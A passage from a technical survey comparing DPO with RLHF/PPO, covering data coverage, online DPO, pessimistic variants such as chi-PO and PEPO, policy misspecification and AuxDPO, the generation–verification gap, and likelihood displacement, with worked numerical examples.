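In a general chat test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's summarisation win rate remains below the one reported for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and PPO. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

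### When responses share features

Density ratios don't account for relationships between responses. In a model with shared features, comparisons between some responses can determine the relative rewards of the rest. Suppose responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the reward is linear in these features. The reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ then equals the gap between $y_2$ and $y_3$, so enough comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ also determine the relative reward of $y_3$.

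Song and colleagues tried this with 100 responses described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response appeared in none of these comparisons, but both DPO and RLHF raised its probability. A second test used 500 unrelated responses, half of which appeared in the data. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, which included some responses with very low rewards.

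For such models, a better measure of coverage compares how much the features vary under $\pi^*$ and under the sampling policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest $C$ for which the feature covariance under $\pi^*$ is at most $C$ times the covariance under the sampling policy in every direction. A large $C$ means that, in some direction, the features vary much more across responses from $\pi^*$ than across the sampled responses.

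### What fresh pairs buy

Kim and colleagues study log-linear policies that can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, with labels that follow Bradley–Terry. They prove that any method that learns from $n$ pairs sampled from the starting policy has, in the worst case, an expected error in the policy's parameters of at least order $\sqrt{C/n}$. Their proof uses a starting policy that rarely generates a response whose reward matters, so most pairs contain no information about that reward, and a better loss function can't make up for this.

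Online DPO can get around this bound. In each round the current policy writes a new batch of pairs, an annotator labels them, and the model minimises the DPO loss on that batch, always with the original reference. Let $r_k$ be the distance of the parameters from their ideal values after $k$ rounds, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage of $\pi^*$ by any policy within distance $r$. Up to constants and logarithms,

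$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

A better policy generates more informative pairs, which reduce the error in the next round. Kim and colleagues call this coverage improvement.

The general bound $C(r)\le e^{2r}$ is enough to show the effect. We start at a distance of 3, where this bound is 403, draw 100 pairs per round and set all constants to 1. The offline column shows $\sqrt{403/n}$ for the same total number of pairs.

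| Total pairs | Online error | Offline error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 300 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The offline method would need about 31,500 pairs to reach the online error of 0.11. The online error stops falling at that level because 100 noisy labels per round determine the parameters only to within about 0.1, even with perfect coverage. The batch size also has to exceed a threshold. With 40 pairs per round, the error bound after the first update is 3.2, which is larger than the initial distance, so the argument fails at the first round.

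Kim and colleagues prove that, above a threshold proportional to the initial coverage constant $C$, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches the noise floor. The linear and quadratic rates for different samplers assume exact gradients, whereas here each round minimises its loss completely and the only limit is the number of labels.

People often summarise the result as $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples for offline DPO and $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for online DPO, where $\varepsilon$ is now the target error in the parameters. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is $10{,}000C$ samples offline and $4.6C$ online. The full online formula is the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the length of the parameter vector. The table uses $C=1000$, which requires $R$ to be at least 3.45.

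| Formula | Pairs for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|
| Offline: $C/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000,000 |
| Online, coverage term only: $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 4,600 |
| Online, complete: larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ | 119,000 |

So the advantage here is a factor of about 84 rather than 2,000. With online sampling, poor coverage no longer multiplies the number of labels needed for high precision, but high precision still takes many labels.

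All these figures leave out very large constants. If we measure errors by ordinary distance, the theorem's condition on the batch size contains the factor $52\,e^{4\beta R}d/\lambda$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of any feature direction under $\pi^*$. Since $\lambda$ is at most $1/d$, this factor is at least $2{,}800\,d^2$ when $\beta R=1$, or 28 million for 100 features. The theorem therefore gives no usable estimate of how many labels a language model needs.

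The lower bound applies to pairs drawn from the starting policy, so other fixed datasets may do better. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampler that takes half its responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover every feature direction. With this sampler, two rounds suffice and the number of samples no longer depends on $C$. But the method requires computing the fixed distribution over all possible responses to every prompt, so it does not carry over directly to text.

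### Online DPO in experiments

On the summarisation task, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with online DPO for five rounds, using a larger reward model to label the pairs. The offline baseline trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, online DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch. The online runs received new labels in every round, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of fresher labels from the benefit of more labels.

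The general chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model started at 32.0%. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three epochs, and online DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. The steady gains fit the theory, though three points are too few to confirm an exponential rate. Offline DPO scored slightly higher than online DPO on several tests of general ability, such as 57.2 against 55.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

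### Pessimism as a repair for offline data

If new labels are too expensive, an algorithm can instead be cautious about responses that the data cover poorly. Offline reinforcement learning calls this approach pessimism, and it scores each option by the worst value consistent with the data. Pessimistic methods can have guarantees that depend only on single-policy coverage. The tuned policy then performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and because the reference covers itself perfectly, the result can't be much worse than the reference.

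Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that, when policies are log-linear, the guarantees of both PPO and DPO depend on coverage of all policies. Song and colleagues, by contrast, find that the two methods have different coverage requirements. The results are compatible because the KL penalty is too weak to rule out policies with extreme density ratios, even within the neighbourhood that RLHF stays in.

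Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the $\chi^2$-divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

The sum is the average density ratio under $\pi$, so this penalty directly measures how badly data from the reference cover the policy. If the policy gives probability 0.1 to a response whose reference probability is $10^{-6}$, that response adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the $\chi^2$-divergence.

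Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), combines both penalties. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Maximising the reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the $\chi^2$-divergence gives

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big(z + \log z\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels, as in DPO. In code, the change is one line that replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ in the loss.

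The extra term has a large effect on rare responses. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, but the learned reward gives 1 to a response with a reference probability of $10^{-4}$. With the KL penalty alone and $\beta=0.1$, this response's probability relative to the others grows by a factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, and the optimal policy produces it 69% of the time. Under the combined penalty, $z+\log z$ rises only from 1 to 11, so $z$ is about 8.8 and the probability stays below 0.1%. The combined penalty also holds back rare responses that are excellent, so $\chi$PO gives up some possible improvement in return for protection from errors.

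Another remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO to raise the probability of responses typical of the reference. Its guarantees require the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that averaging the probabilities of any two policies in the set gives another policy in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this, and Huang and colleagues show that without convexity the method can lose its single-policy guarantee.

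The theorem for $\chi$PO assumes that the preference data come from the reference policy. Many datasets violate this assumption. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a range of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the explicit penalty with disagreement between models. Its method, PEPO, splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a slightly more conservative version of DPO on each. It then corrects the resulting policies to put them on a common scale, gives each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and renormalises.

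Suppose two policies give three responses the following probabilities, and ignore the correction.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Second policy | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| PEPO | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Each policy gives a high probability to a response that has a low probability under the other, so PEPO mostly generates the response that is fairly likely under both. To sample without computing the full distribution, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the smaller of the two policies' probabilities for it divided by the proposing policy's probability. In the example, it accepts 42% of proposals. Sampling takes longer when the policies differ more. A faster approximation applies the minimum token by token.

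Barla and colleagues prove that the gap in $J$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C^*$ is the average density ratio for $\pi^*$, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $N$ the number of pairs, and $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ the numbers of prompts and responses. The theorem covers only tabular policies, and for 100-token responses $|\mathcal Y|^2$ is about $10^{940}$. It also calls for an ensemble of at least 7,500 policies in that case. The experiments worked best with two or three, because more policies means less data for each.

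In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then fell considerably, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The table compares the pessimistic methods at their best epochs on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

| Model | PEPO | $\chi$PO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

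This setting favours PEPO, since UltraFeedback breaks the assumptions of the other two methods. PEPO's output is also a rule for combining several models, so it is unsuitable as a starting point for further training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a method for general policies can have a single-policy guarantee without knowledge of the data distribution.

### PPO's reward model has the same data

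PPO's reward model is usually trained on the same fixed dataset as DPO, which is an obvious objection to blaming that dataset for DPO's shortcomings. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues from information theory that training a reward model can only lose information about the preferences, and that sampling from the policy adds none. It also proves that DPO and RLHF give the same policy, regardless of the dataset's coverage or number of labels, if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent the same functions and both methods find their exact optimum within the available policies.

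This result does not apply to Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes different sets of rewards for the two methods. PPO's learned reward is bounded, while DPO's implicit reward can grow without limit for a response missing from the data. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF fails on their counterexample if the learned reward for $y_3$ can go to infinity, but argue that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. PPO also computes its KL penalty on responses outside the dataset. This uses no new preferences, only the reference policy's probabilities, which are available for any response.

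Neither advantage supplies missing labels. Kim and colleagues' lower bound applies to every method that estimates the policy from pairs sampled from the starting model, including fitting a reward model to those pairs and then running PPO. Online DPO has the same limitation when a frozen reward model labels the pairs, because the policy then converges towards the reward model's preferences instead of people's. Kim and colleagues also prove an error bound for a related method that trains the policy to match a reward model's score differences. Sampling more from the policy can't bring that bound below the reward model's error, measured on responses from $\pi^*$.

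Swamy and colleagues nevertheless note that methods with a reward model and online sampling usually do better in practice. In controlled summarisation experiments with Pythia models, they trained both the offline and the online method with the DPO loss, so a difference in optimiser could not explain the gap. They found evidence against explanations based only on better regularisation, a computational benefit of sampling from the policy, or the wider data that a reward model can use.

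They favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward function takes fewer comparisons to learn than a complex policy, so it may be more accurate on responses outside the data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. The simplicity must lie in the function the reward model learns rather than in its size, because developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

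## What if the model cannot represent the ideal policy?

DPO and exact RLHF share an optimum if the policy class, the set of policies that the model's weights can produce, contains $\pi^*$. The proof for tabular policies relies on this condition to match every reward gap at once. For each prompt, a language model with 10 billion weights has to spread probability over about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so it can't represent most distributions, and nobody can check whether it can represent $\pi^*$.

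When $\pi^*$ is outside the policy class, RLHF and DPO each end at the closest available policy, but they measure closeness differently. $J$ falls short of its maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, so exact RLHF with the correct reward minimises this divergence. DPO minimises the error in preference probabilities on the pairs in the dataset. Both measures are zero at $\pi^*$, so both methods reach it if the class contains it and the data cover every pair. Otherwise they can end at very different policies.

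### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write DPO's measure explicitly. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ the true chance that $i$ wins, and $q_{ij}(\theta)$ the chance that the policy implies. In expectation over the labels, DPO minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,q_{ij}(\theta)\big).$$

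This is the earlier split of the loss into label entropy and KL divergence, summed over pairs. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express. If the true reward is in that set, the KL sum can reach zero and the number of comparisons per pair doesn't matter. Otherwise, the pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence, so the tuned policy depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

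Their example has one prompt and three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform, which corresponds to $\theta=0$. The implicit rewards are then $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a constant, and no single $\theta$ matches the reward differences for all three pairs of responses.

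| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Matching $\theta$ at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | −0.5 |

If labellers compare only responses 1 and 3, DPO with $\beta=1$ ends at $\theta=1$. The probabilities become 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. The labels correctly rank response 1 above response 3, but this policy can favour response 1 over response 3 only by raising $\theta$, which takes probability away from response 2, the best of the three. The gradient of the expected reward at the start is $-1/3$, so policy gradient with the true reward would lower $\theta$ from the first step.

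But those comparisons alone would give a reward model no information about response 2 either. A fairer test includes a few comparisons of the other pairs. Suppose 98% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and each of the other pairs gets 1%. Unlimited labels in these proportions determine all three reward gaps, and a flexible reward model learns them exactly. DPO still ends at $\theta=0.91$. The table also includes the two sets of counts that Gopalan and colleagues tested, all at $\beta=1$.

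| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 98% of comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.91 | 0.639, 0.104, 0.257 | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of 1 and 3, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.472, 0.212, 0.316 | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.204, 0.482, 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
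| Exact RLHF | −0.995 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| $\pi^*$ | None | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 2.58 | 2.31 |

Exact RLHF also fails to reach $\pi^*$, because no $\theta$ produces it. But with the correct reward, the resulting policy can't have a lower expected reward than the reference policy, since the reference is in the set being optimized over.

The uniform reference gives every response a probability of 1/3, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' guarantee, which also assumes that the implicit reward is nearly correct on the reference's own responses, an assumption that no value of $\theta$ satisfies here.

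Gopalan and colleagues develop their theory for large $\beta$, where the tuned policy stays near the reference and its implicit reward is almost linear in the weights. In this example the gaps in implicit reward between responses are exactly linear, so DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction at every $\beta$, although the effect on expected reward varies. With only responses 1 and 3 compared and $\beta=10$, DPO ends at $\theta=0.1$ and the expected reward falls only to 1.97. At $\beta=0.1$ it ends at $\theta=10$ and almost always gives response 1, which brings the expected reward back to 2.00, whereas exact RLHF with the true reward would reach nearly 3.

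### Absorbing the mismatch with extra variables

Near the reference, a quadratic approximation of $J$ gives a simple formula for the RLHF solution. It is a single natural-gradient step,

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac1\beta\,F^{-1}\,\nabla V(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the reference's parameter vector, $F$ its Fisher information matrix, and $\nabla V(\theta_0)$ the gradient of the expected reward there. Two reward functions with the same gradient at the reference therefore lead to the same tuned policy. In the example this gradient is $(r_1-r_2)/3$, so response 3's reward has no effect on the approximate solution. DPO nevertheless adjusts $\theta$ to fit comparisons that involve response 3.

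Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets must be chosen so that, if they were rewards, their gradient at the reference would be zero. Here that means $\delta_1=\delta_2$. With $\beta=1$, setting $\theta=-0.5$ and $\delta_1-\delta_3=1.5$ matches all three reward gaps exactly, so the number of comparisons per pair no longer matters as long as the data determine every gap. If labellers compared only responses 1 and 3, the offsets alone could fit the labels, and the data would not determine $\theta$.

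Gopalan and colleagues obtained $\theta=-0.50$ with both the unequal and the equal counts. The expected reward is then 2.20, better than DPO's but below exact RLHF's 2.42. The shortfall comes from the approximation, which is crude at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=10$ it gives $\theta=-0.050$, close to the exact $-0.053$.

For a language model, AuxDPO trains two offsets per preference pair, which are not part of the final policy, and penalises violations of the gradient condition within each batch. The table shows how many questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. One set of models was trained on UltraFeedback and the other on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the probability of preferred responses.

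| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

In another test, on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO ranked chosen responses above rejected ones more often than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The advantage over DPO was significant when training changed only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the explanation, because a model with fewer trainable weights can express fewer policies. But the experiments include no RLHF baseline, so they can't establish that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution. The offsets might also help for another reason, such as absorbing noisy labels. AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the processors,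 versus 26 GiB for DPO.

### Which model is too limited?

In RLHF, the reward model can also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods according to whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains $\pi^*$. It assumes unlimited labels and measures success by $J$ with the true reward.

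The three-response example can illustrate the main cases, using the dataset in which 98% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3 and setting $\beta=1$. The restricted policy has the single parameter $\theta$, and the restricted reward model can only give the three responses scores of $w$, $-w$ and 0. The unrestricted policy and reward model can represent any policy and any scores.

| What is restricted | $J$ for RLHF | $J$ for DPO | General result |
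|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.31 | 2.31 | Both methods reach $\pi^*$ |
| Policy | 2.15 | 1.62 | RLHF is never worse |
| Reward model | 1.62 | 2.31 | DPO is never worse |
| Both, in the same way | 1.62 | 1.62 | The methods are equal |

DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is restricted but the policy is flexible. Fitting the restricted reward model gives the same compromise as fitting the restricted DPO policy, $w=0.91$, and RLHF then finds the best policy for the wrong reward. With DPO, the flexible policy can fit the true reward gaps directly.

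When the reward model and the policy are restricted in the same way, RLHF and DPO produce the same suboptimal policy. This extends the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved to the case where neither model class contains its target. If one class is larger than the other but both are still too small to contain their targets, either method can perform better.

Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO can beat both methods when the restrictions match, because sampling from the current policy changes the weights on the pairs. In the example, if people label pairs sampled from the current policy, training from the reference ends at $\theta=-0.87$, where $J$ is 2.15, very close to the best available value. The fixed dataset contained almost no comparisons with response 2, but online training collects more of them as that response becomes more likely.

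Fresh pairs don't always remove the disadvantage of a restricted policy. Shi and colleagues give a numerical counterexample in which online DPO remains worse than exact RLHF, even with a sampler that makes the DPO gradient resemble the gradient of $J$. The two gradients are close only when the errors in the reward gaps are small, and a policy that can't match all the gaps will always have some error.

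Their experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. The results agreed with the theory when only one of the two models was restricted. When both were restricted, the methods still differed, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak.

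Shi and colleagues argue that a limited policy is a more realistic problem than a limited reward model, because the ideal policy is often more complicated than the reward. But developers have also used small reward models to tune large policies. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tuned a policy with 175 billion parameters using a reward model with 6 billion. Both limitations can therefore occur together, and the theory then predicts that neither PPO nor DPO will be consistently better.

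### The success that these comparisons assume

The comparisons by Gopalan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues define the RLHF policy as the exact maximiser of $J$ for the learned reward. If the policy is restricted and the reward is correct, the RLHF policy is therefore by definition the best one available. A convergence theorem for PPO would have to prove that PPO finds that policy. The theorems closest to PPO as used in practice guarantee only convergence to stationary points, and restricting the policy can create bad stationary points.

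In the earlier example with features −1, 0 and 1, this can reverse the ranking, because gradient ascent on $J$ from $\theta=-1$ ends with a slightly lower $J$ than DPO. Gradient ascent from the uniform reference reaches the best available policy, so the failure depends on the starting point. But the theorem that RLHF is never worse does not cover cases where the optimiser gets stuck.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* is a partial exception, because it also analyses the optimisation in RLHF. For log-linear policies, it proves that the gap in the learned objective shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}/\beta$ after $t$ steps of a modified natural policy gradient algorithm (not PPO). The proof requires the feature vectors of all responses to all training prompts to be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many features as prompt–response combinations. Such a policy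 is effectively tabular on the training prompts, so the result does not cover policies that are too restricted to represent the ideal one.

### How many comparisons does each method need?

Even if both classes contain their targets, one may be easier to learn from limited data. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* studies this for linear rewards with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies with $d_P$ features. With exact optimisation and $n$ comparisons, the statistical errors in the bounds are of order

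$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\;\;\text{for RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\;\;\text{for DPO}.$$

Suppose the reward model and the policy each have 100 features and $\beta=0.1$. Ignoring constants and coverage, RLHF has the smaller bound up to 10,000 comparisons, and DPO does beyond that. If the two models use the same features, both methods fit the same logistic regression, with the reward's coefficients equal to $\beta$ times the policy's. They end at the same policy, so the smaller bound applies to both, and the switch at 10,000 comparisons doesn't mean that the better method changes there.

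The comparison is more informative when the numbers of features differ. A reward with 100 features may need a policy with 10,000, particularly when responses take many steps, and RLHF then has fewer coefficients to estimate than DPO. If the reward class does not contain the true reward, RLHF's bound gains a constant error that more data can't remove. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by reducing $\beta$ as $n$ grows, if the policy class still contains a good enough approximation. This agrees with the case where a restricted reward model favours DPO.

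Shi and colleagues show how a policy can be harder to learn than a reward even when both have the same number of features. Suppose a two-token response earns a reward of 1 if its second token is good and 0 otherwise. After first token A, the reference generates a good second token half the time, and after first token B it never does. The reward model only has to learn what makes a second token good. The ideal policy must also generate A more often than the reference does, because A makes a good second token possible. At $\beta=1$, it raises the log-odds of A by $\log\big((1+e)/2\big)=0.62$, which depends on the reference's probabilities as well as the reward.

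Their theorem concerns a two-token problem in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The policy's coefficients for that token mix the reward with the value of the possible endings, so nearly all $d$ of them can be nonzero. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the estimation errors satisfy

$$\text{reward model: } O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}\Big), \qquad \text{DPO: } \Omega\Big(\frac dn\Big),$$

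up to logarithmic factors in the first bound. $O$ marks an upper limit and $\Omega$ a lower limit. With $d=1000$ and $k=5$, and again ignoring constants, the bounds are as follows.

| Comparisons | Upper limit for the reward model | Lower limit for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.131 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

The bounds separate the two methods only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, which is 29,000 here. For larger $n$, the bounds allow either method to have the smaller error. A reward estimator that searches directly for the best $k$ features has an upper bound on its error of order $k\log d/n$, which preserves the advantage for all $n$, but that search generally requires too much computation to be practical.

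The theorem also needs an estimator that uses the sparsity. Shi and colleagues penalise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero, and they fix the coefficients for the second token at their correct values. Ordinary reward-model training has no such penalty, so any advantage in practice depends on whether training tends to find simple solutions without one. The errors measure how well each method fits reward differences on the observed pairs, not how good the final policy is.

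The experiment with real text used between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs and no sparsity penalty. When data were scarce, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, for both overall quality and safety labels. This result fits the theory but can't show that sparsity caused the difference.

### Is judging easier than writing?

The sparse example is an instance of the generation–verification gap, which Swamy and colleagues favour as the explanation for the online advantage. They prove that, with exact optimisation and a policy class that can represent the result, RLHF restricted to simple rewards gives the same policy as a maximum-likelihood search over the policies optimal for those rewards. DPO could in principle search the same smaller set of policies, but nobody knows a practical way to impose that restriction on a policy directly.

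One objection to this explanation is that the reward model and the policy share an architecture, a starting point and a dataset, so the reward model is not restricted to a smaller set of functions. Swamy and colleagues respond that neural network training tends to find simple functions when they fit the data, even in a large network. The hypothesis depends on this tendency, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it but have not agreed on one.

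In their summarisation experiments, the offline method trained with DPO on human comparisons. For the online method, the current model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO. Both methods used the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps, and the online method won more often with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, without new human labels.

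Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. Adding prompts to nearly triple the training set for online DPO barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made optimisation easier. A round of online DPO still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, though the advantage should have disappeared if it came from reward models benefiting from more varied data.

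A more direct test used the same kind of network to judge summaries in three ways: as an ordinary reward model with one score per summary, as a sum of token log-probabilities, and as DPO's implicit reward, which subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from that sum. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell in that order, as did the quality of the summary each model picked from a large set of candidates. Representing preferences through token probabilities therefore made the network less accurate even on data like the training data. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as those of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

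If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which are easy to write, and found that online training gained at most about one percentage point. They also tried replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A judge then needs to know the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

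Both results could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement. For ROUGE-L, the reward model had no access to the human summary for a new prompt, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help. Another epoch of offline DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model had not reached the maximum.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should close with unlimited human data, because enough comparisons would determine the ideal policy directly. In the experiments, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset was far too small. That is plausible, but if so, the experiments couldn't test this prediction. They claim only to have found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

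The experiments cover one task and one family of models. They support training a separate reward model and applying it to new responses, but PPO's clipping and critic did not contribute to the gains.

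## Why can DPO make the preferred response less likely?

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that labellers preferred, even those in the training data, while the loss keeps improving. Several research groups noticed this in early 2024. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of the effect and called it likelihood displacement.

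DPO can make the preferred response less likely because its loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Let $u$ be the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred response and $v$ the same for the rejected one. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(u-v))$, so adding the same number to $u$ and $v$ doesn't change it. If $\beta=0.1$, $u=-10$ and $v=-30$, the loss is 0.127, down from 0.693 at $u=v=0$, but the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference.

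### How one response drags down another

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. The DPO descent direction is

$$-\nabla\mathcal L = \beta s\,(g_w-g_l), \qquad s=\sigma\big(\beta(v-u)\big).$$

The weight $s$ affects only the length of the step, not its direction, and it shrinks slowly as $u-v$ grows. At $\beta=0.1$, $s$ is still 0.12 when $u-v$ reaches 20, when the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of almost 500 million.

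A small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\eta\beta s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)\;\text{ for } y_w, \qquad \eta\beta s\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)\;\text{ for } y_l.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $\eta\beta s\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap never shrinks. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

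Training on a single pair can't make the preferred response less likely if every response has its own logit, because the first bracket is then $1-\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which is positive. In a neural network, the same weights determine both probabilities. Similar responses depend on these weights in similar ways, so making one less likely also makes the other less likely. For example, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the brackets are −1 and −3, and both responses become less likely. Similarity alone isn't enough, because the rejected response's gradient must also be longer than the preferred response's.

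*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2025) measured this overlap on the UltraFeedback test set with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of pairs. A pair lowers the probability of its own preferred response only if the product also exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, so 71.4% is an upper limit on the share of pairs that do this. Some pairs in the dataset contain two nearly identical responses. In one, both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds only that he is the protagonist.

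The lost probability must go to other responses, and which ones gain depends on the geometry of the model's internal vectors. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden state $h$, which encodes the text so far, and the token's vector $W_z$. If training moves only $h$, DPO moves it in the direction $W_w-W_l$, where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Tokens whose vectors point in that direction gain the most.

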